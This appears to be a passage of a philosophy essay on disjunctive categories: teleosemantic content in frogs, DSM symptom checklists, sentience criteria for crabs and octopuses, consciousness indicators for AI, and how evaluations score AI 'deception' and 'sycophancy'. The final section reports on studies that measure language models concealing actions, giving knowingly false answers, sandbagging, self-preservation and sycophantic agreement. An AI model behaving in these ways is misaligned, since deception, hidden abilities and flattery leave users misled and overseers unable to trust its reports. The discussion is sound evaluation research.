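But real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains being small and nutritious just as well as being a mosquito does, and neither explains the other. Artiga concludes that the firing means "aphid or mosquito or leafhopper" and so on. He finds this "slightly disjunctive content" acceptable and thinks "bug" would be a good enough translation.

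This disjunction does less harm than "dog or fox", because dragonflies gain from catching any of these insects, whereas foxes contributed nothing to the success of X. Still, it is odd that the theory yields a list when the insects on it share the obvious feature of being food for dragonflies. Artiga excludes "food" because it doesn't explain the other features. He also judges how much a feature explains partly by counting the other features it accounts for, so if two candidates explain different features, the result may depend on how finely we divide those features.

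### Functions without natural selection

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics allows more sources of function. On his account, a system that represents things must produce some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes only just meets it. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome. Finally, the system must produce the outcome through inner states that stand in useful relations to the world, such as correlating with some fact.

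Including survival helps with a creature that has no ancestors. Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident in a swamp and forming an exact physical copy of him. His friends wouldn't notice if this Swampman took his place. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on standard teleological theories none of his states has content. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that he has thoughts may be wrong, just as it would be wrong to think there could be water without H2O. On Shea's theory, Swampman's states could presumably acquire content once they had helped to keep him alive.

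Adding sources of function doesn't by itself show which meaning a state has. Shea's account of content resembles Millikan's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that his account also leads to meanings that are too specific. Some critics think his requirements are so weak that too many systems qualify as representing things.

### New routes to the same fact

Dretske thought that learning could solve the distality problem. He began with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. These pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they swim up to their deaths. It looks as if the magnets have misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment is, but Dretske saw that this doesn't follow:

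1. The magnets indicate oxygen-free sediment only by indicating the local direction of magnetic north. Selection favoured both, so they might mean only "magnetic north is this way", which is true even near the bar magnet.
2. Suppose that the bacteria could also find the sediment by sensing dim light. Their inner state might then mean "magnetic north or dim light", which is again true near the bar magnet.
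3. Adding more built-in senses only lengthens this list of nearer stimuli. As long as the list is closed, the state could mean the whole list.
4. Now take an animal that can learn any number of new signs of the same distant fact. There is no fixed list of signs that its state has the function of indicating, and only the distant fact stays the same.
5. So the state means the distant fact.

Barry Loewer replied in 1987 that an animal's learning ends at death. By then it has used a finite number of signs, which we could in principle list. The state could mean that one of the listed signs is present, however long the list is. Dretske might answer that we should include signs the animal could have learned but didn't. But a proper function depends on what actually happened, so he would need to explain why signs the animal never used affect the function of its state.

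The argument also does not help with animals whose perception is innate, such as the frog. Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement in 1988, though he still thought content could explain behaviour only if the animal had acquired it by learning. The idea still has supporters. Garson suggested in 2019 that Neander should adopt a strategy like Dretske's for the distality problem, and Schulte argued against this in 2022.

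### Accepting several contents

Some philosophers doubt that the frog's signal has a single meaning, and Daniel Dennett sees no problem with its lacking one. Papineau argued in 1998 that contents are indeterminate in creatures without beliefs and desires, but he had given up that view by 2016, when he proposed that the signal means "flying insect".

Bergman compares the frog's signal with vague words. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but it clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair, and people can still communicate with it. The possible meanings of the frog's signal are also limited. They range from features that the frog can detect to features that benefit it, and "distant helicopter" is not among them. Bergman imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there". The frog could still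 use the sentence to decide what to do.

He also argues that philosophers can't agree on which answer a correct theory should give, and that the best explanation of their disagreement is that no single answer is correct. This is only moderately persuasive, because people often disagree about questions that do have answers. But he also suggests that the signal has several contents, each suited to a different explanation. "Frog food" helps to explain why snapping has been worthwhile, and "small, dark, moving thing" helps to explain what triggers the snap. Accepting both contents does not seem to lead to any mistake about the frog.

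Goode and Griffiths also accept several contents, but they match each one to the interests of different scientists, with "fly" for ecologists and "moving black dot" for those who study the frog's nervous system. Frances Egan goes further and treats content as a gloss that scientists put on a computational explanation to suit what they want to explain, not as part of the explanation's core. Artiga objects to Goode and Griffiths that if content depends on an observer's interests, we can't use it to explain how minds arise in nature. Bergman avoids this objection because on his account the several contents come from the frog's history, regardless of anyone's interests.

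Millikan returned to the frog example in "Teleosemantics and the Frogs" (2024), complaining that the huge literature on it has passed on a distorted and simplistic picture of teleosemantics.

If we allow several contents in frogs, we may have to allow them in people too. Bergman replies that human beliefs take part in inferences, which he thinks is enough to give them determinate contents. There is at least a visible difference, since someone who learns that the animal in the field was a fox will stop thinking it was a dog, and nothing similar seems to happen when a frog swallows a pellet.

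Anyone who wants to count an animal's mistakes still has to choose which content to assign to its signals. The frog that snapped at 40 flies and 10 specks of dirt was wrong a fifth of the time if its signal means "fly", and never wrong if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Similarly, a fish's nociceptor may fire when something presses hard on the skin without injuring it. The firing is a false alarm if it means "damage", but correct if it means "strong pressure".

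## Checklists of signs in psychiatry and in tests for sentience

As with a firing nociceptor, whether a symptom is a false alarm depends on what we take it to signal. A person may sleep badly because of depression, a new baby or a noisy street. No single symptom identifies the cause, so psychiatrists use a checklist criterion, which assigns a label to anything that meets enough items on a list, without requiring any particular item. Researchers use the same kind of rule to assess whether crabs can feel pain.

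### From a checklist to a disjunction

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists nine symptoms of a major depressive episode: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, restlessness or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and thoughts of death or suicide. To qualify, a person must have at least five of these for two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. We can count the ways of doing this:

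1. There are 126 ways to have exactly five of the nine symptoms, 84 ways to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and 1 to have all nine. That makes 256.
2. Some of these include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest, so they draw only on the other seven symptoms. There are 21 ways to have five of those seven, 7 ways to have six and 1 to have all of them, which makes 29.
3. 256 − 29 = 227.

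Written out in full, the criterion is therefore a disjunction of 227 combinations of symptoms. A list of only the 105 qualifying sets of five would pick out the same people, because anyone who qualifies with six or more symptoms also has one of those sets.

If a rule requires k items out of n, any two people who meet it share at least 2k − n items. For depression, the minimum is one item. One patient might have depressed mood, insomnia, fatigue, guilt and poor concentration. Another might have lost interest in everything, sleep twelve hours a day, lose weight, pace about and think of suicide. They share only the item for disturbed sleep, which one meets by sleeping too little and the other by sleeping too much. Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021), in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, report that the 227 combinations become 10,377 if we count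 the parts of such compound symptoms separately.

The number is much larger for post-traumatic stress disorder. According to *Comparison of DSM-5 and proposed ICD-11 criteria for PTSD*, the current edition of the manual requires at least one symptom of re-experiencing the event, one of avoidance, two of altered thinking and mood, and two of heightened arousal. These groups contain five, two, seven and six symptoms, so there are 31, 3, 120 and 57 ways to meet the respective requirements. Multiplying these gives 636,120 combinations, the figure in the title of Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013), *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. The previous edition allowed 79,794. The manual had gained only three symptoms and one extra group, so most of the eightfold increase comes from the arithmetic of combinations and gives little information about patients.

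### Which combinations patients have

Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, found 1,030 different combinations of symptoms among 3,703 depressed outpatients at the start of a large American treatment trial. Of these combinations, 501 occurred in only one patient each, and the most common occurred in only 1.8 percent of patients. The 1,030 is not comparable with the 227 above, because Fried and Nesse split some of the compound symptoms and their data allowed 4,096 combinations. They concluded that the variety casts doubt on depression as a single syndrome and might help explain why it is hard to show that treatments work.

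The manual also offers narrower labels, which are supposed to pick out more uniform groups. For example, a patient has melancholic depression if they also meet a second checklist, which includes waking early and feeling worse in the morning. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues tested whether these groups are more uniform, using data from the same trial. They found 646 combinations of symptoms among 1,053 melancholic patients and 891 among 1,443 others, or about 0.6 per patient in both groups. A second checklist can add as much variety as it removes, because patients can meet it in different ways.

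However, counting symptom combinations gives rare and common ones equal weight. Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, analysed data on 155,474 people with one of four conditions. In each dataset, the most common 1 percent of combinations covered between a third and four fifths of people. National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* reports that the ten most common combinations covered 55 percent of people with depression and 70 percent of those with post-traumatic stress disorder. It also argues that counting exaggerates variety, because two patients who share eight symptoms and differ in a ninth count as having different combinations.

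This is a fair criticism of the count, but a few common combinations don't show that patients have one condition either. If nine unrelated symptoms each occurred in 80 percent of a group of patients, 13 percent would have all nine by chance, while any particular combination of exactly five would occur in about one patient in 1,900. Frequent symptoms produce a few common combinations whether or not anything connects them. Spiller and colleagues attribute the pattern in their data to connections between symptoms, which probably do contribute, but we still need to know what those connections are.

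### Three reasons why signs go together

*Deconstructing the construct* (Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues, 2013) compares three models of how a construct such as depression relates to the signs we use to measure it.

- *A common cause.* The construct causes the signs, as the measles virus causes spots and fever. Patients can differ in their signs and still have the same illness.
- *An index.* The signs make up the construct. Someone's socioeconomic status, for instance, may combine income, education and occupation. Losing a job lowers it, but low status isn't a hidden thing that made the person lose the job.
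- *A network.* The signs cause one another. Bad sleep causes fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, and failing at work brings on guilt and more bad sleep. "Depression" is then a name for the whole system.

A long disjunction is harmless if its items have a common cause, because they are then only different ways of detecting it. It's also harmless in an index, if we use the index for its intended purpose and don't expect it to explain anything. It causes trouble when people build an index and then treat it as a common cause. In *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (2015), Fried and Nesse argue that adding up symptoms to measure severity is valid only if depression is a single condition and every symptom is an equally good sign of its severity. They review evidence that sad mood, insomnia, poor concentration and suicidal thoughts differ in their biology and in other ways.

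A network is harder to judge. Two patients may have symptoms from different parts of it and share no state, but the label still supports some predictions, because a patient with one symptom is likely to develop the symptoms linked to it.

It would be convenient if we could choose between these models by checking whether the signs correlate, but both a common cause and a network produce correlations. Take 100 people and two symptoms:

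| | Fatigue | No fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 34 | 16 |
| No insomnia | 16 | 34 |

A common cause could produce these figures. Suppose half of the 100 people have a hidden illness that gives them an 80 percent chance of each symptom, and the others have a 20 percent chance of each. Within each group, people with insomnia are just as likely to be tired as people without it. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) describes this kind of independence as the usual assumption of common-cause models. The expected number of people with both symptoms is 50 × 0.64 + 50 × 0.04 = 34, and the other cells can be calculated in the same way.

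The same table can arise without the illness. If half the people sleep badly for any reason at all, and fatigue follows in 68 percent of them but occurs in only 32 percent of those who sleep well, the expected number with both is 50 × 0.68, which is again 34, and the rest of the table is the same too. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) proves more generally that a class of models with hidden causes gives exactly the same probabilities as a class of network models.

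We can tell the two models apart by treating one symptom. If we cure everyone's insomnia with earplugs, the common-cause model implies that 50 people will still be tired, because earplugs don't treat the illness, while the network model implies that only 32 will be. Real cases are messier, since a hidden illness and a causal link between symptoms can both be present, but experiments like this provide evidence that more questionnaires don't.

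Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) give some support to the network model in *The Small World of Psychopathology*. They built a network from the overlap between symptom lists in the manual, and found that disorders close together in the network tend to occur in the same patients. Their simulations of depression and generalised anxiety also reproduced population statistics for both. But given the equivalence just described, a good fit to such statistics can't rule out a common cause.

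### Agreement with the right tests and not the wrong ones

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it names. The standard check is whether the test agrees with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agrees less well with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who set out this method in 1959, recommended measuring several traits by several methods to see whether the agreement comes from the trait or the method.

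Suppose a questionnaire for depression has a correlation of 0.6 with a clinical interview for depression and 0.7 with a questionnaire for anxiety. Although 0.6 looks respectable on its own, the depression questionnaire correlates more strongly with a test of something else. It may be measuring general distress, or a habit of choosing high scores on forms.

*Reconstructing Psychopathology* (2025) grouped symptoms by how they occur together, instead of by diagnosis, and then looked for the DSM's disorders among the groups. Some disorders formed coherent syndromes, while others were notably mixed. *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms*, a commentary on these results, explains that many disorders either break up into smaller syndromes or merge into larger ones. Breaking up suggests that a disorder's checklist has poor convergent validity, because its items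 don't belong together, while merging suggests poor discriminant validity, because items from other checklists belong with them too.

A construct that passes both tests still need not be a common cause. Insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration could form a tight network with few links to anything else. Tests of those three symptoms would then agree with one another but not with tests of phobias, for example, even though no single state caused all three. The two tests can still identify lists whose items have no connection at all.

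### Diseases as property clusters

A defender of checklist diagnoses can answer that we should expect symptoms to vary among patients with the same diagnosis. If diseases are clusters of properties, like biological species, a patient can lack several typical symptoms and still have the disease.

Chloé de Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* defends a strict version of this view, arguing that if diseases are natural kinds, each has an underlying mechanism that explains why its other features occur together. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage the insulation around nerve fibres. This explains why patients have lesions on brain scans, why many improve on drugs that dampen the immune system, and why they tend to get worse over time. It also explains why their symptoms differ, since damage to the optic nerve affects sight and damage elsewhere may affect the bladder. A checklist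 for multiple sclerosis could therefore be a very long disjunction without being gerrymandered.

The defence doesn't automatically extend to depression. De Canson allows that depression and anxiety, as psychiatrists now define them, may not match the real diseases. She adds that people who meet the criteria would still be ill and need treatment. Some medical categories are known to be mixed. "Fever of unknown origin", for example, groups together patients who share only a symptom, and doctors don't look for a single mechanism behind it.

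Eiko Fried, who earlier counted the 1,030 combinations, now defends a looser version. In *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, Fried (2026) says that the properties relevant to mental health, which include debts and childhood adversity as well as symptoms, cluster because some make others more likely. Because the clusters have no sharp boundaries, Fried thinks that psychiatrists impose diagnoses rather than discover them, and that one set of boundaries may suit treatment while another suits research or insurance.

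This makes the great variety among patients much less puzzling, but it also limits what a diagnosis can explain. On Fried's account, a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder summarises someone's problems, including their bad sleep, but doesn't explain them. The account is also compatible with almost any amount of variety, so the variety is only weak evidence for it. De Canson's version is easier to refute, since it would be wrong about a disease if no mechanism turned up. For depression, I currently trust Fried's looser version more, mainly because nobody has found a mechanism that explains depression as damaged nerve insulation explains multiple sclerosis.

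Kendler warns in *The Phenomenology of Major Depression* that psychiatrists have come to treat the DSM criteria as if they were all there is to know about a disorder. If the criteria are only signs, a symptom outside the nine listed for major depression can also be evidence of it, although the checklist gives that symptom no weight.

### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

In 2021 the UK government wanted to know whether its animal welfare law should cover decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters, and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. It commissioned a review from a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, used eight criteria:

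1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors with those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own neurotransmitters change its responses to harmful stimuli in the way we would expect if it felt pain.
5. It trades off harm against reward, for example by putting up with a stronger shock to keep a better shell.
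6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by guarding or rubbing a wound.
7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with other things, or learns new ways to avoid them.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by choosing a place where it has received one.

The team rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, from very low to very high. They then counted the criteria with a high or very high rating. Seven or eight counted as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong, three or four as substantial, and two as some evidence. If fewer than two criteria had such a rating, they called sentience unknown or unlikely.

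Octopuses met seven criteria, all except the trade-off, for which the team had medium confidence. True crabs met five, and nautiluses, distant relatives of the octopus, met only one. The evidence for squid, cuttlefish and lobsters was substantial. The review covered more than 300 studies, but as Schnell, Crump and Birch (2021) explain in *Octopus, crabs and lobsters feel pain*, researchers have studied some of these animals far more than others, so a low score may mean only that nobody has run the experiments.

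The rule that five criteria amount to strong evidence allows 93 different combinations, and any two animals that meet it share at least two criteria. That is much better than the four-item pain test, which two animals could pass without sharing any items. But the criteria aren't independent. An animal can't have pathways between nociceptors and integrative brain regions without having both, so an animal that meets the third criterion also meets the first two. Its anatomy alone therefore counts as "substantial" evidence of sentience.

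The list also mixes two kinds of sign. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* describes the framework as covering both neural mechanisms that could generate sentience, such as nociceptors, and behaviour that sentience would be likely to produce, such as guarding. Finding both is more persuasive than finding two behaviours, since a severed spinal cord can produce a withdrawal but has no integrative brain region. The inference still requires pain to link the mechanism to the behaviour, and under the "spine-pain" hypothesis about crabs it does not.

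Birch and colleagues recommended that the law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including nautiluses. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that the government agreed to extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to them. The recommendation is a sensible precaution, like the laboratory rule about painkillers, but it doesn't imply that a nautilus probably feels pain.

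### Consciousness as a natural kind

Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne suggested a way to improve such lists in a 2010 paper on patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but seem unaware of anything. They proposed that we treat consciousness as a natural kind whose signs should cluster. Bayne and colleagues developed the idea in *Tests for Consciousness in Humans and Beyond* (2024). In outline, the method is:

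1. Begin with healthy adults, who can tell us what they experience. Look for abilities and patterns of brain activity that are present when they report seeing something and absent when they report seeing nothing.
2. Check whether these signs go together more closely than we would otherwise expect. If they do, some common state probably explains why.
3. Use the signs on people who can't report anything, such as unresponsive patients or infants. If most of the signs are present, infer that the person is conscious.
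4. Revise the list when one sign often occurs without the others, and then extend it step by step to less familiar cases.

In a 2006 experiment, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a patient diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis. Her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers who did the same. A sceptic could say that the words triggered the activity automatically. On the natural-kind strategy, we answer by looking for other signs in the cluster, and each one we find makes the sceptic's explanation less likely.

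Birch has proposed a similar test for bees. Linking two events separated by a gap, quickly reversing a learnt rule and some other kinds of learning seem to be easier for people when they consciously perceive the stimulus. Experimenters can stop people from consciously seeing an image by showing another straight after it. If this method impaired all these kinds of learning in bees, but not simpler learning, they would probably all depend on the same thing in bees too.

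This method improves on counting because it tests whether the items on a list belong together instead of assuming they do. But it has two serious difficulties. First, the signs may not cluster. Elizabeth Irvine has argued that scientists' different measures of consciousness pick out different phenomena, and that "consciousness" isn't a useful scientific kind. If the signs don't cluster, we will at least find out, because the method will fail at its second step.

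The other difficulty arises if the signs do cluster. We chose them by what people report, so the state behind them might be the ability to notice and report things rather than experience itself. Ian Phillips argued in 2018 that treating consciousness as a natural kind doesn't overcome this problem, and that we should be humble about what we can know. The scope is uncertain too, since the human cluster might come from a mechanism that only mammals have or from a broad type of processing that they share with bees. Evidence from humans fits both possibilities, much as evidence from jadeite fits claims about jadeite alone and claims about jade in general. A defender can rightly reply that every science extends its kinds beyond the first samples and corrects them along the way. But chemists who extended "jade" to a new stone could analyse it, whereas we have no independent way to check whether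 a bee is conscious.

### Signs copied from human text

In the essay *What Has Feelings?* (2023), Kristin Andrews and Birch point out that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which includes descriptions of how people in pain talk and act. A model can therefore produce the signs of feeling because people have described them, whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, though the model needn't intend to deceive anyone. The same explanation doesn't apply to a crab that guards its wound, because the crab hasn't learned from human descriptions of pain.

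The problem concerns the strength of evidence. In the earlier example, guarding was eight times as likely in wounded animals that were in pain as in those that weren't. If a language model would write convincingly about its pain 95 percent of the time whether or not it had any, the ratio is one, and the writing is not evidence that the model feels pain or that it feels nothing.

Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, tried a text version of the trade-off criterion in 2024. They asked language models to play a game in which the option with the most points came with a penalty described as "pain". Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly chose that option when the stated pain was mild and switched to others once it passed some level. This pattern would count towards sentience in a hermit crab, but in a model it could come from the many stories and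 arguments in its training data in which people accept small pains for a reward and refuse great ones. Keeling and colleagues didn't claim that the models felt pain.

One could try to restore the value of the signs by controlling what a system learns. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have suggested keeping an AI away from human discussions of consciousness, then testing whether it comes up with ideas about the subject on its own, such as the thought that a mind might survive the body. But feelings appear in almost all human writing, so it would be very hard to remove every trace of them and still have a system that can converse well enough to take the test.

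### Indicators drawn from theories

If behaviour can't settle the matter, we can look at the process behind it, as Block did with his look-up machine. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took this approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They went through scientific theories of consciousness, asked what each takes consciousness to require, and restated the answers as properties that we can look for in a computer system. Their fourteen indicators include these:

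- *Global workspace theory* holds that a state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Its indicators include a workspace with limited capacity, and the broadcast of its contents to every specialised module.
- *Higher-order theories* hold that a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it. One indicator is a mechanism that sorts reliable perceptions from noise.
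- *Attention schema theory* holds that consciousness depends on a model of one's own attention. Its indicator is a model that predicts and controls what the system attends to.

The others come from theories of feedback in perception and of prediction, and from work on agency and the body. Butlin, Long and colleagues assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers dispute. On that assumption, they judged that no system at the time was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. A shorter version with more authors, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, appeared in 2025. It keeps the method and treats each indicator as evidence that should raise or lower our confidence, not as proof.

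The indicators are harder to fake by copying human text, because writing about a global workspace doesn't give a system one. They can still mislead if engineers deliberately build simple versions. For example, a small program could have a limited store that sends its contents to four modules, but few people would think it conscious.

The indicators also face the disjunction problem. Suppose that one system has all four indicators from global workspace theory, and another has one indicator from each of four rival theories. Both score four. If global workspace theory is true, the first system has a good claim to be conscious. The second may satisfy none of the theories, since each requires more than the one indicator it has. A simple total would hide this difference, so it seems better to score a system on each theory separately and then weight the scores by how likely we think each theory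 is. The final figure would depend heavily on those weights, and experts disagree widely about them.

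## Categories of behaviour in evaluations of AI systems

Evaluations of language models often report how much "deception", "sycophancy" or "misalignment" a model shows. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, and misalignment is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users intend. Each label works as a disjunctive predicate because it covers several behaviours, any of which counts. A single total for a label can therefore hide differences between those behaviours.

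### Two models that both score 10 percent

Imagine a test of deception with 1,000 items. In 500 of them a model answers questions, and it fails an item if it gives a false answer although it knows the right one. In the other 500 it carries out tasks with files and email, and it fails if it conceals something it has done. Model A gives 100 false answers and conceals nothing. Model B conceals 100 actions and gives no false answers. Both fail 100 items out of 1,000, so both score 10 percent for deception. Their rates in other kinds of work would be very different:

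| Work | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions and 500 tasks (the test) | 10% | 10% |
| Questions only | 20% | 0% |
| Tasks only | 0% | 20% |
| 800 questions and 200 tasks | 16% | 4% |

The models tie only because the test has as many questions as tasks. A company that wants a model to answer customers' questions would do much better with B, and one that wants a model to manage its files would do better with A, but neither company can tell this from the shared score.

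The score is also a poor basis for predicting whether a remedy will work. Suppose a developer adds a fact-checking program that catches nine out of ten false answers. Model A's score falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while model B's stays at 10 percent. A program that compares the model's reports with a log of its actions would help with B but not with A. Someone who had tested the fact-checker only on A might claim that it cuts deception by 90 percent. This is the same mistake as expecting ibuprofen to help people with lupus because it helped people with arthritis.

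"Deception" would be a better category if models that give false answers usually also conceal their actions, and if training that reduces one behaviour also reduces the other. We can test this by checking whether the behaviours vary together across many models, and whether changing one behaviour in a single model changes the others.

The total score on a real questionnaire can mislead in much the same way. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) had five language models fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma on behalf of 627 invented people. The invented people tended to judge themselves less harshly than the real patients on whom researchers had validated the questionnaire, but to worry more about what others would think. If we added the scores for self-judgement and worry together, these differences could offset each other, and a model could look close to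 the patients while being wrong about them in both respects.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models to assess how well their designers had established construct validity. The team narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 445, filtering by keyword, by automatic screening and then by hand. Twenty-nine experts read and coded the remaining articles.

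Of these articles, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 percent) concerned something contested, with many possible definitions or no clear one. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example and note that alignment benchmarks often have this problem. The definition described a composite of several abilities or traits in 61.2 percent of cases and a single one in 36.5 percent.

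A composite can be useful, as socioeconomic status is, but its designers need to show that the parts belong together or report them separately. Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was said to measure, and 35.2 percent compared it with other benchmarks for something similar, the obvious check of convergent validity. Only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

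These counts are slightly uncertain. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, and only 8.1 percent of the benchmarks it included concerned alignment. So it shows that designers often don't check whether the parts of a composite belong together, but it doesn't establish how often composites like "deception" combine parts that don't.

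### Scores that rise and fall together

The best evidence for lumping comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. It grouped the behaviours under honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and scheming. In one scenario, a user who claims experience at a start-up accelerator presses the model to withdraw its criticism of a flawed business plan. Another language model graded every conversation from 1 to 5.

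Models that scored higher on one of the 37 behaviours tended to score higher on the others. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3 percent were positive, and the average was 0.54. Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can. This total captured 60.2 percent of the variation, and the next best one captured 7.8 percent. They conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, rather like general intelligence in people.

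The individual figures are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Strategic deception correlated with the general total at 0.96, so the total accounts for about 93 percent of the differences between models on it. Sandbagging, or hiding one's abilities, correlated with the total at only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent. Most people would call both deception. However, nearly every model got close to full marks on sandbagging, and a test that every model passes can't correlate strongly with anything. Harder scenarios might bring the two correlations closer.

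Self-preservation was the only behaviour that correlated negatively with the total, at −0.11. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be in tension with the rest of alignment. The result gives us a reason to treat self-preservation as separate but hardly any reason to treat it as opposed, because a correlation this small could easily arise by chance among 24 models.

It is also uncertain what the general total measures. It correlated at 0.72 with an index of the models' overall ability, so perhaps half of its variation reflects how capable a model is. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the statistics are unstable because there are fewer models than behaviours. They also point out that developers may apply similar training to every behaviour. Models from a company that spends a lot on safety would then do well on honesty, privacy and corrigibility, even if the company had to fix each of them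 separately. We could use the correlations to guess how a new model from that company will score, but not to conclude that training a model to be honest will also make it protect people's privacy.

The grading may also make the behaviours look more alike than they are. The grading model's scores agreed well with those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.84 on 50 test conversations. But when graders had to identify which faults a model had shown, the overlap between human and machine was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for different behaviours may therefore partly reflect a general impression of how good the reply was.

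How many factors we find also depends on the statistical model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed a far larger sample, the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks had in common. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns suspected that, although it looks like general ability, it was mostly a proxy for size.

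He therefore built a model with two changes. It included each language model's size as an influence on its abilities, and it let scores rise along an S-shaped curve, since they cannot exceed 100 percent and guessing keeps them above zero. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. One mainly covered simple counting and parsing, another covered tasks that need some grasp of meaning, and the smallest covered tasks with many steps.

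Kearns takes this to show that the single general factor was an illusion caused by size. But he also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and without size, and it found almost the same three factors, at 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the curve seems to be responsible for most of the split. He then used the abilities in his model to predict scores on a task he had left out. The average error was lower than with abilities from a rival method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

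None of his tasks concerned deception or any other misbehaviour, so we can't infer from the thesis how many kinds of misalignment there are. But its results are a reason for caution about Petrova and Burden's single factor. Even with 4,395 models, changing the assumed shape of a curve increased the number of factors from one to three, and Petrova and Burden had only 24 models.

### Changing one behaviour to see what else changes

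Correlations across models can't show whether two behaviours depend on each other in any one model, for the same reason that questionnaires couldn't show whether insomnia causes fatigue. But researchers can directly alter one behaviour in a language model and measure the others.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this for three behaviours. *Sycophantic agreement* is repeating a user's false claim when the model knows the right answer, as when a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model goes along with it. *Genuine agreement* is repeating a claim that is true. *Sycophantic praise* is flattering the user, whether or not the claim is true. Their method has three steps:

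1. Record the model's internal activity on many examples that show the behaviour and many that don't.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in which the activity shifts when the behaviour is present.
3. Add some of that direction to the activity while the model is composing a reply, and count how often each of the three behaviours occurs.

In a model with 30 billion parameters, pushing along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour's rate by 16.6 percentage points on average, and the rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point on average. Pushing along the direction for praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4. The separation was weaker in a smaller model from another company, where pushing along the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9. It was also weaker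 on harder questions about common misconceptions.

These results favour splitting the category. Stopping a model from flattering people may not stop it from agreeing with their mistakes. If a developer suppresses agreement in general, the model may also stop agreeing with people who are right.

Other researchers had already raised or lowered "sycophancy" as a whole. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this can happen even if sycophancy is several distinct behaviours, because a direction taken from mixed examples will overlap with the direction for each kind in the mixture. Pushing along it therefore changes several behaviours at once.

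Sycophantic agreement may itself have subtypes, though according to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), earlier studies had not tried to separate them. Giving way on a matter of fact and going along with someone's opinion could be as distinct as agreement and praise.

Changing the activity that produces praise in a model can't rule out an earlier common cause of agreement and praise that the change doesn't affect. Training is an obvious candidate. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and if people rate both agreement and flattery highly, the training will encourage both. "Sycophancy" could then be a good category for someone choosing how to train a model but a poor one for someone adjusting an existing model.

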